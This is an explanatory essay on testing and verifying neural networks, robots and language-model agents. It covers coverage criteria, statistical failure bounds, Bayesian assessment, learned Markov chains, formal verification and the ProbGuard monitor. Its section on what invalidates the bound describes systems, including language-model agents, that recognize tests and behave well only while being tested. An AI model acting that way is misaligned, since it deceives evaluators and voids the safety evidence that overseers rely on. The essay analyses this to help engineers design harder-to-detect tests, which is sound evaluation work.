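Coverage measured with a positive threshold also depends on the scale of the neurons' outputs. Multiplying a ReLU layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 does not change the network's answers. But many more neurons may then exceed a threshold of 0.5, so without normalisation the same tests can give higher coverage.

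Testers of code rely partly on the assumption that inputs taking the same path through a program tend to succeed or fail together. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, note that adversarial inputs break this assumption for neural networks. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change designed to cause an error. The original and altered inputs can activate nearly the same neurons yet receive different labels.

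Yuan and colleagues also trained a small network on digits and plotted the outputs of two of its neurons. Images of the digit 1 alone were enough to cover both. Similarly, a test set with no pictures of a wet floor could reach 100% neuron coverage on the robot's camera network.

Sekhon tried to improve neuron coverage with a measure that takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires the tests to produce every on–off combination for each pair among the three. Ten random inputs averaged 8.9% on this measure, compared with 30.5% on neuron coverage. With 550 generated inputs, the new measure rose only to 31%, while neuron coverage reached 98.5%. The stricter measure leaves more room to distinguish good tests from poor ones, but these figures don't show that test sets with higher scores find more faults.

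### What the correlation studies found

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks, used three methods to generate adversarial inputs for each, and retrained each network separately on each method's inputs, which gave 75 more. They then compared coverage with measures of robustness, which is how well a network withstands small changes to its input.

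One of these measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change to the input must be before the network can switch to a wrong answer. Neuron coverage was slightly negatively correlated with this score, with a Kendall's τ of −0.16 to −0.29. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in 58% to 64.5% of pairs. Dong and colleagues also looked at changes after retraining and found no criterion for which larger gains in coverage went with larger gains in robustness.

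This study is weaker evidence against coverage than its title suggests. In the main comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a tester wants to know, which is whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a given network. The retraining results are closer to practice, but retraining changes the whole network, whereas a programmer can correct one faulty line without changing the rest. Dong and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why more coverage did not bring more robustness.

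Aghababaeyan and colleagues address the tester's question directly. For each of six combinations of a network and an image collection, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). They compared only test sets of equal size, which removes the effect of size that Inozemtseva and Holmes had found in code.

Many misclassifications have the same cause, so counting each one as a separate fault would overstate the number of faults. The team grouped errors with similar images and similar wrong labels, and counted each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on part of one group at a time. In one network, accuracy on the rest of that group rose from zero to 67% on average, compared with 28% on the other groups. The groups therefore approximate separate faults reasonably well, though some clearly overlap.

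Of 210 combinations of criterion, network and size, only 18 showed a significant positive correlation between coverage and faults:

| Measure | Configurations with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
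| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 of 30 |
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |

If there were no relation, chance would produce about 5 positive results in 210, so there may be a weak relation in some settings. With 60 test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.15. But the results are unstable. For LeNet-1, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 with faults in sets of 100 images and +0.32 in sets of 200, so a tester could not rely on this measure.

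Geometric diversity, the measure in the last row, doesn't look at the network under test. A separate image-recognition network turns every test image into a list of features, and the measure is

det(V · Vᵀ),

where each row of V holds the features of one image. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with feature lists of length 1, it is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. Adding near-copies of the same picture therefore does little for the score.

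Diversity was the only measure with a consistent positive correlation, but the correlation was not strong, lying between 0.25 and 0.39 for four of the six combinations. Like the robot's log, diversity is also limited to what someone collected, so even a very diverse set of photographs of dry corridors does not test a model on wet floors.

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues took programs that generate adversarial inputs, added a reward for activating more varied neurons, and examined the resulting inputs. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, raising neuron coverage can make the inputs less natural, and coverage can even be negatively correlated with fault detection. This matters more in practice than a missing correlation, because a team that works towards a coverage target may end up with worse tests.

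Researchers who propose a coverage criterion often show that adversarial inputs increase it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that earlier studies found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when the test sets contained adversarial inputs, but no significant correlation when they contained only natural inputs, which are most of what a delivery robot encounters.

### The dispute over Neural Coverage

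Yuan and colleagues accept much of this criticism and blame the thresholds. They list eight requirements for a good criterion, including that it should use the exact outputs of neurons, take account of how neurons in a layer vary together, and have no settings for the user to choose. They report that the results of existing criteria are highly sensitive to such settings and that the inventors of these criteria give little guidance on choosing them.

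Their own criterion, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the outputs spread. For a single neuron it is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a layer of m neurons it is

(1/m²) · (sum of the absolute values of all variances and covariances),

where a covariance describes how two neurons vary together. The total is the sum over all layers. Yuan and colleagues tested it on nine networks, including some that process text and some that generate images. They report that it correlates with the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal errors, and that using it to steer test generation produced more varied errors and more natural inputs.

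Kim and colleagues reply that this is not a coverage criterion at all, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If a tester adds two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

The larger test set includes everything in the smaller one, so it can't be a worse test of the network.

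Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and chose to ignore any tests that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. With the same four tests, the score stays at 100 if +10 and −10 come first, because the later pair is ignored, but goes from 25 to 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and up to 10.42% below it on the larger ImageNet collection.

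A 10% drop would be tolerable in a rough guide. The lack of an upper limit is a more serious problem for anyone deciding when to stop testing, because a score of 40 can't be expressed as a share of a maximum. The score also adds up contributions from layers whose outputs may have very different scales, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. Multiplying a ReLU layer's outputs by 10, and compensating in the next layer, would multiply the ReLU layer's contribution by 100 without changing what the network does.

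Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues tested the criterion. Yuan and colleagues had no real faults to test against, so they decided in advance which test sets were better. For example, they ranked 10,000 ordinary images above a set made from 1,000 of them by adding small adversarial perturbations that did not change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues ran both kinds of set on 101 networks with artificial faults. The ordinary images detected 44 of the faults and the altered images detected 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result does not support assuming that they are worse.

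In a further check, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were grouped into 40 clusters of similar images, and one image was picked from each. By that measure, these 40 images represented the diversity of the whole set. Reaching 100% cluster coverage therefore takes only 0.4% of the images, which makes it a weak requirement.

The two sides disagree less about what Neural Coverage is good for. Kim and colleagues think the test generation study was properly designed and agree that the score can help steer a generator. They don't accept it as a target for developers, and they point out that thresholds, though crude, ensure that coverage never falls when someone adds a test. Their objection is convincing for acceptance decisions, because an acceptance rule needs a fixed list and a known maximum. Kim and colleagues recommend judging future criteria by how well they respond to real or artificial faults,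 using a series of test sets, each containing the one before.

### Coverage as a guide to new tests

Critics of coverage targets, such as Inozemtseva and Holmes, still recommend coverage for finding under-tested parts of a program. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never execute, though executing the line proves little about whether it is correct. The operator can likewise treat the robot's count of zero for driving on over a wet floor as a good reason to stage that test.

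Gaps in coverage are less informative for networks than for code, because an uncovered neuron has usually influenced the results anyway. It's also hard to tell from an uncovered neuron which test input is missing, such as a photograph of a wet floor. Programs can search for such inputs automatically. *DeepXplore* takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until they disagree and more neurons become active. No human has to judge the outputs, because at least one of the networks must be wrong when they disagree. Sekhon found that this method misses errors that all the networks share and flags some inputs that the network under test handled correctly.

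It is still uncertain whether the coverage term in such a search helps, because Yuan and colleagues found benefits and Harel-Canada and colleagues, using different criteria, found harm. A team can test this on its own network by running the generator with and without the coverage term for the same length of time and counting the distinct errors each run finds.

The same problem arises for agents built on language models, which act through tools such as file search or a command line. The simplest criterion requires the tests to call each tool at least once. For an agent with 12 tools, very few tests are needed to meet it, and they can leave most of the 144 ordered pairs of tools and 1,728 sequences of three untried. The arguments passed to each tool matter even more than the order of the calls. A test in which the agent deletes one temporary file covers the "delete" tool, but doesn't show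 whether the agent would delete a user's documents.

Like the robot's log, a list of transitions taken from recorded runs omits whatever didn't happen in those runs. The state machine that Cho and colleagues built for the coding agent SWE-agent has 25 states and 51 transitions. Tests that exercise all 51 achieve full transition coverage, but 25 states allow 625 ordered pairs, and an engineer can't tell from the machine alone which of the other 574 are impossible and which the agent never took. The engineer can make a better list from the agent's permissions, because these include actions that it has never taken.

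## Statistical testing and the claims it supports

If an operator draws 2,995 deliveries at random from the kind the robot will make in use, and none of them fails, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails in at most 1 delivery in 1,000. Coverage does not support such a claim, because it ignores how often each situation occurs and how often the system fails in it. Statistical testing measures failures directly and needs neither a list of states nor a model of the robot. But claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many runs without a failure, so nobody can demonstrate the failure rates required of aircraft software by testing alone.

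### How to run the test

The operator starts with the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations the robot will meet in use. It includes how often each destination, parcel weight, time of day and floor condition occurs. A reliability figure has no meaning without one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site, and that nobody could convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

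The operator also has to define failure before the first run and record each kind of failure separately. Stopping on a dry floor and driving over a wet one are both mistakes, but a needless stop only delays a parcel. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor for driverless cars that can also intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, and not which mistake it made, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

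The operator then draws runs independently from the profile. If all of them succeed, the zero-occurrence bound gives the claim they support:

| Failure probability per run is at most | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

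At 100 deliveries a day, 2,995 runs take a month.

A robot that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. A robot that fails in 1 delivery in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The operator can allow one failure by planning about 4,740 runs instead, which raises the chance of passing to 31% for the robot that fails 1 time in 2,000.

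The operator must choose between these plans before starting. Suppose they plan 2,995 runs, see one failure, and only then extend the test to 4,740. A robot that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

The natural measure for a system that runs continuously is its failure rate λ per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that λ is at most one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

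Civil aviation uses this figure for catastrophic failures. It is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system meeting it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A test that reliably distinguishes this system from one ten times as likely to fail has to continue until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average.

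Developers usually fix each fault they find, so the software improves during testing. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once its developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

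The exception is a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. Flight-control software processes ten or more inputs a second, whereas an emergency shutdown system may get one a month. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 days of testing for the once-a-month system. But a person or program must also check each of the 14 million answers, which takes more than four years at ten seconds per check.

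Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Their answer for the probability of t more failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. If we count runs instead of hours, a robot with 1,000 failure-free deliveries has about a 3% chance of completing another 30,000 without a failure.

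One recommendation is to design the surroundings so that the software does not need such extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 failure-free tests, which is often feasible. The robot's operator could similarly add a bumper switch that cuts the motor.

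Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such protections is justified only with evidence that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. In tests on a million inputs, several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A mechanical switch has less in common with the robot's software than two programs have with each other, but water on the floor could cause both the software's vision and the brakes that the switch relies on to fail.

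### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software can reduce the amount of testing needed. In Bayesian inference, this evidence enters through a prior over the failure probability. But a complete prior contains many details that nobody has evidence for. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and uses the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with them.

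Suppose an analysis of the robot's software justifies 50% confidence that it never fails, and the operator assumes nothing else. If the software is imperfect, let x be its failure probability per run. After k successful runs, the probability that the next m also succeed is

[0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)^k].

The worst case is an intermediate failure probability x, because a robot with a tiny x will probably keep succeeding, and the successful runs so far are strong evidence against a large x. For 1,000 past and 1,000 future runs, the worst-case x is about 0.09%, and the formula gives an 83% chance that all the future runs succeed. An observer without prior knowledge gets 50%. With 30,000 future runs instead, the formula gives 54% and the observer gets 3%.

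The same test therefore supports a much stronger claim under this method, but only because of the prior confidence. If the operator starts with 10% confidence in perfection instead of 50%, the 83% falls to 48%, and with 90% it rises to 97%. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such confidence is easy to justify. If all ten systems built with a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, their formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a 92% chance that the next one will succeed. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

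A single failure proves that the software is not perfect. If the assessor has specified no other beliefs, the worst-case probability of future success then falls to zero, however many runs succeeded. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, argue that this result accurately reflects how little the assessor has claimed. To avoid a worst case of zero, the assessor needs evidence that the failure probability is probably very small even if it is not zero.

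They also calculate how much more testing is needed when an assessor assumes less about the prior. Suppose an assessor wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and assumes the worst within each range, it takes 46,861.

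After fixing the fault behind a failure, testers can start counting again from zero, or they can keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that the second option is more cautious. With the uniform prior, the same claim then takes 9,229 demands in total.

Conservative Bayesian inference can require fewer or more test miles than other methods. In a driverless-car example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), it reaches high confidence after 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 275 million in an earlier study that used no prior evidence. If the cars have already caused 43 deaths, it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods. The method is useful when an operator has solid evidence from outside the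 tests, but it can't replace that evidence, so readers should ask where the prior confidence came from.

### Random tests or tests from every class

In random testing, almost all runs cover common situations. In 1,000 deliveries drawn from the profile, the robot encounters about four wet floors. An alternative is partition testing, in which a tester divides the inputs into classes and tests each class. Testing to a coverage criterion is a form of partition testing, with one class for each state or branch.

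Which approach finds more faults depends on where the faults are. Suppose the robot drives on at 10% of wet floors and never fails elsewhere. A thousand random runs then have a 33% chance of exposing the fault. Reserving 30 of those runs for wet floors raises the chance to 96%.

Suppose instead that the robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs in dry corridors and never fails on wet floors. Random testing then finds the fault with a probability of 63%. Splitting the runs equally between wet and dry floors lowers this to 39%, because half of them go to a class without failures. Reserving only 30 runs for wet floors lowers it to 62%, a very small loss compared with the gain in the first case.

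A tester who allocates tests to classes in exact proportion to their shares of the profile is at least as likely to find a failure as one who tests at random. With class shares wᵢ and failure probabilities θᵢ, the chance that n such tests all succeed is the product of the terms (1 − θᵢ)^(n·wᵢ), which is never greater than the chance for random tests, (1 − Σ wᵢθᵢ)ⁿ. The advantage is usually slight. For the wet-floor fault, four wet runs and 996 dry ones raise the chance of detection from 33% to 34%. Large gains require extra tests in a class that fails more often than average, so the tester needs a good idea of where the failures are.

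Classes help most when their members succeed or fail together. If the robot always drove on over wet floors, one test would be enough.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of testing driverless cars. Scenario-based testing concentrates on high-risk situations, while mile-based testing accumulates ordinary driving. In the paper's models, neither is always better.

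Partition tests can also support a claim about use, but only if the tester weights the results by the profile. If b_wet and b_dry are upper bounds on the failure probability in the two classes, the failure probability per run is at most

0.4% · b_wet + 99.6% · b_dry.

Without any tests on wet floors, b_wet is 100% and this class adds 0.4 percentage points. With 299 successful tests, it adds only 0.004.

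### Starting the robot on a wet floor

The operator needs 299 stops to put an upper bound of 1% on the robot's probability of driving on. Collecting them would take about 75,000 ordinary runs, but the operator could stage them in a few days.

Staging also lets an engineer override the policy and make the robot drive on, an experiment that logging cannot replace. If 299 forced crossings produce no collision, the probability of a collision when driving on is at most 1%. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so the risk of such a collision is at most 1 in 10,000 per wet floor, or about 1 in 2.5 million per delivery if wet floors stay at 0.4% of runs. The forced crossings must resemble the ones the robot would make by itself, for example in speed.

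However, the robot may respond to more than the wet floor in front of it. If h stands for what happened earlier in the run, its overall propensity to drive on is

Σ P(h | wet floor) · π(drive on | wet floor, h),

summed over all histories h. An artificial start has to reproduce the part of the history that affects the decision.

Suppose the software fails to stop at 30% of wet floors when the robot is late and always stops otherwise. The robot is late in a fifth of real encounters, so its overall propensity to drive on is 6%. An engineer places the robot in front of a puddle 299 times with a fresh schedule, so it is never late, and it stops every time. The engineer then reports an upper bound of 1%, a sixth of the true rate. Repeating the same test thousands of times would move the bound even further below the true rate.

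It is safer to start each test well before the puddle and draw the robot's schedule, load, speed and battery level from ordinary runs. For an agent built on a language model, the history includes the earlier instructions, tool results and mistakes in its context. A test that starts at the dangerous decision with a clean prompt may leave out what would have led the agent to choose wrongly.

### Testing a fitted chain on new traces

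TraceToChain, the procedure in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, clusters the agents' steps into states, fits a chain to the smoothed counts, and then tests whether the next step depends only on the current state. Every run ends in success or failure, so the chain predicts the share of runs that will have succeeded after any number of steps.

The order test compares this chain with a second-order one, in which the next step depends on the last two states. The second-order chain always fits the data at least as well, because it has more parameters. The procedure therefore calculates

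ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that each fitted chain gives to the traces and k is its number of parameters. If ΔAIC is positive, the improvement does not justify the extra parameters, and the simpler chain passes. With five states, the second-order chain has about 120 more parameters, so ℓ has to improve by more than 120 before the simpler chain fails.

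Four wet floors can't improve the fit by nearly that much. If the robot's history matters only on wet floors, the chain will pass the order test, and the operator will have no warning that the staged tests need to reproduce that history.

A second check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. Both checks are necessary. In 15 simulated datasets where the next step depended on the last two states, the order test rejected every fitted chain and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none.

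The main evaluation used seven simulated sets of traces, modelled on existing agent frameworks, with 400 runs each. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of the runs in each set and predicted the other half. The largest gap between the predicted and observed share of successful runs, at any number of steps, had a median of 0.048 across the seven sets and a maximum of 0.053.

These errors are small enough for questions such as whether an agent will succeed in 60% or 80% of its tasks, but far too large for a claim about 1 run in 1,000. With 200 test runs, chance alone often produces gaps of about five percentage points, so the evaluation could not have confirmed much greater accuracy.

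The simulated traces also came from Markov chains with some noise added. The results show that TraceToChain can recover a chain when there is one, but they don't show that agents behave like chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges this and leaves two sets of more realistic traces for future work, from SWE-bench (software repair) and τ-bench (conversations with customers). Those traces first need consistent descriptions of each step.

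A fitted chain can assign a probability to a sequence of events that no run contained, by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, while a direct test has to wait for the whole sequence to occur. But the chain's estimate depends on assumptions about history and unseen transitions that the zero-occurrence bound does not require. For acceptance, the operator should test the robot itself and use the chain to decide which situations to stage.

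### What invalidates the bound

Test runs that share hidden conditions can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the robot never keeps driving over a wet floor in good light but does so in 2% of encounters in poor light, and half of all days have poor light. Its overall failure rate is then 1%. If the operator stages one encounter on each of 299 days, the robot has a 5% chance of passing, as intended. If the operator stages all 299 on one day, the chance rises to about 50%, because the robot always passes in good light and almost never does in poor light.

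*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when repeated trials share a hidden condition that affects their success, they are more likely to all succeed than independent trials with the same average probability of success. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if a conservative assessor can't rule out such dependence and the other evidence is weak, further failure-free runs can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026) call independence "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor.

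A software update raises a different problem, because the bound applies to the version the operator tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. If the robot gets new software every two weeks and makes 100 deliveries a day, no version reaches 2,995 runs. Salako and Muhammad mention methods that carry evidence over from an earlier version, but some require reason to believe the change was an improvement.

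The effect of a changed profile is easier to bound. If no kind of delivery becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the overall failure probability can grow at most c-fold. After 2,995 successful runs, a change with c = 5 weakens the bound from 0.1% to 0.5%. If wet floors rise from 0.4% to 50% of runs, c is 125 and the bound is 12.5%. The 299 staged encounters give a much tighter bound on driving on over wet floors, at 1% of encounters and therefore 0.5% of all runs under the new profile. If a new kind of situation appears, such as the ramp to the loading bay, there is no finite c and the old tests give no bound for it.

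The check for failures can also be unreliable. If it detects each failure with probability d, the operator has to divide the bound on the failure rate by d. With a camera system that detects 80% of collisions, 2,995 runs without a recorded collision give a bound of 0.125%, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,744 runs. If the check can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, the test gives no bound on that failure's rate.

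Some decisions are hard to judge even with a complete recording. As Salako and Muhammad note in the 2026 paper, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong. Their method doesn't account for errors in these judgements.

The bound may fail completely if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the full exhaust controls only then. Engineers can also cause such a difference without intending to deceive anyone. If they retrain the robot on earlier staged tests in which every puddle had a tripod beside it, the robot may learn to stop for the tripod instead of the puddle.

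Suppose the robot recognizes a share q of the staged tests as tests and always stops in those. The 299 successful tests then limit its propensity to drive on in ordinary use to about 1%/(1 − q), which is 10% for q = 0.9. If it recognizes every test, the results set no limit, and further tests of the same kind can't reveal the problem. Comparing the staged tests with the ordinary log doesn't help much, because the log's four encounters are compatible with a propensity of up to 53%.

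The operator can make a test harder to detect by placing puddles on ordinary delivery routes, without marked test areas or special instructions. For a language-model agent, engineers can build tests from recorded tasks and keep the same tools, file names and style of request. They can also check whether people or another program can tell the tests from real tasks. If either does so much more often than chance, the agent may be able to as well, in which case the bound applies only to its behaviour under test.

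## Formal verification and the gap between model and system

A proof can cover situations that nobody has recorded or tested. If an engineer proves that the robot's controller stops for every wetness reading above a certain level, that result holds even if the log contains only four wet floors. But the proof is about a mathematical object, such as a network's weights or a table of transition probabilities. If the operator learned that object from the log, the proof can't cover anything missing from the log.

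### Proving a property for every input

Suppose the robot's controller is a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, a wetness reading w and a reading c of how clear the path is. It has two ReLU neurons,

h₁ = max(0, 2c − w) and h₂ = max(0, c + w),

and the robot drives on if the score h₁ − h₂ is positive. The operator wants a proof that the robot stops whenever w is at least 0.6, however clear the path looks.

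Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, calculates the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. With w between 0.6 and 1 and c between 0 and 1, 2c − w lies between −1 and 1.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.4. h₂ lies between 0.6 and 2. This puts the score between 0 − 2 = −2 and 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes positive numbers, the method can't prove that the robot stops. But the score can never actually reach 0.8, because h₁ reaches 1.4 only when c is 1 and h₂ falls to 0.6 only when c is 0. The method bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for both depending on the same c.

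Splitting the problem into cases recovers this information. If 2c − w is negative, h₁ is 0 and the score is −(c + w), which is at most −0.6. Otherwise, the score is (2c − w) − (c + w) = c − 2w, which is at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The score is negative in both cases, so the robot stops for all of the infinitely many readings in the range.

If the operator asks for the same proof from w = 0.4 upwards, the case analysis finds a counterexample. With w = 0.4 and c = 1, the score is 0.2 and the robot drives on. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that uses only interval bounds is incomplete.

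A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. Bounds rule out many of them. In the example, c + w is always positive, so h₂ is always on and only two of the four cases remain.

The proof covers sensor readings rather than floors. If a thin film of water produces a reading of 0.4, the robot may drive over a wet floor without contradicting the proof. The operator has to test the sensor to find out which readings wet floors produce.

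### From aircraft controllers to image classifiers

Reluplex, published in 2017, was an early complete verifier that could handle networks of practical interest. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. Its developers applied it to 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, so checking all 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations would be impossible. They also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

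Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, and all tools ran on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which again compared tools by speed and by how well they handle large problems.

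The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much its inputs can vary, as well as on its number of neurons. A benchmark from the 2022 competition used an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to change. A small network can be harder to verify if all its inputs vary widely.

The meaning of a property also depends on the inputs. The aircraft networks take physical quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can specify "an intruder straight ahead and approaching" as a range for each input, but nobody can specify "wet floor" as a range for each pixel of a camera image. The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image alters the answer. A proof of local robustness for a photograph of a puddle covers an enormous number of slightly altered versions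 of that photograph, but not the same puddle from another angle. With four such photographs, the operator can prove local robustness only in a small neighbourhood around each one, so the result still depends on which images someone recorded.

### Model checking a learned chain

Model checking applies the same idea to states and transitions. A model checker is a program that takes a model and a property, such as "the robot never reaches an unsafe state", and calculates whether the property holds or how probable it is. It doesn't have to simulate runs, so it can also handle runs of unlimited length.

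Suppose the robot's log records ten steps a second. While the robot waits for a lift, at each step it keeps waiting with a probability of 99.8%, boards with a probability of 0.1%, and gives up with a probability of 0.1%. If p is the probability that it eventually gives up, then

p = 0.998·p + 0.001,

which gives p = 50%. A real model checker solves one such equation for every state at once.

The model checker's answer is exact for the model, including any mistakes in it. Once the operator has pruned "wet floor", the model cannot reach that state, so the checker confirms that the robot stops whenever it is on a wet floor. It would also confirm that the robot keeps driving whenever it is on a wet floor, because any statement about every wet floor is true if the model contains none. The ramp to the loading bay is unreachable in the model too, although nobody deleted it.

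If the model is a Markov decision process that includes driving on as an action, a model checker can cover that action by calculating the worst result any policy could cause. Suppose wet floors occur in 0.4% of runs, and the operator enters a 12% probability of a collision when the robot drives on over one. At worst, with a policy that always drives on, the robot would collide on a wet floor in about 0.05% of runs. This calculation doesn't need an estimate of how often the robot would drive on, but it does need the 12%, which the log can't supply because it contains no examples of that action.

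Even when no state or transition is missing, small errors in a learned chain's probabilities can produce large errors in the result. If the estimates for the lift are 0.15% for boarding and 0.05% for giving up, instead of 0.1% for each, the calculated probability of giving up falls from 50% to 25%. The small errors add up over the about 500 steps that the robot spends waiting.

### What ProbGuard's guarantee requires

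Wang and colleagues address this amplification in *ProbGuard*, their monitor for agents. They want a PAC guarantee (probably approximately correct). With probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the learned chain's probability of staying safe should be within ε of the real one. Their condition for each state is

n ≥ (1.1·B)² · H,

where n is the number of visits and H is the threshold for estimating the state's transition probabilities within ε, which was 92 to 363 visits in the earlier 40-state example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The factor B limits how much transition errors can grow over a run, and the 1.1 allows for the bias that smoothing introduces. For the lift, B is about 500, because the chance of leaving the waiting state at each step is 1 in 500.

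B was between 1 and 481 in the household tasks of Wang and colleagues, and between 10⁷ and 10⁸ in the driving tests, where the car rarely changes state. With B = 10⁷ and H = 92, the condition requires about 10¹⁶ visits to each state, or about 35 million years in each state at ten control cycles a second.

The guarantee also needs a complete list of states. Wang and colleagues take their theorem from earlier work, which assumes that the modeller knows all the states and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities. The learned chain lists only the states in the recorded runs, so it does not satisfy this assumption.

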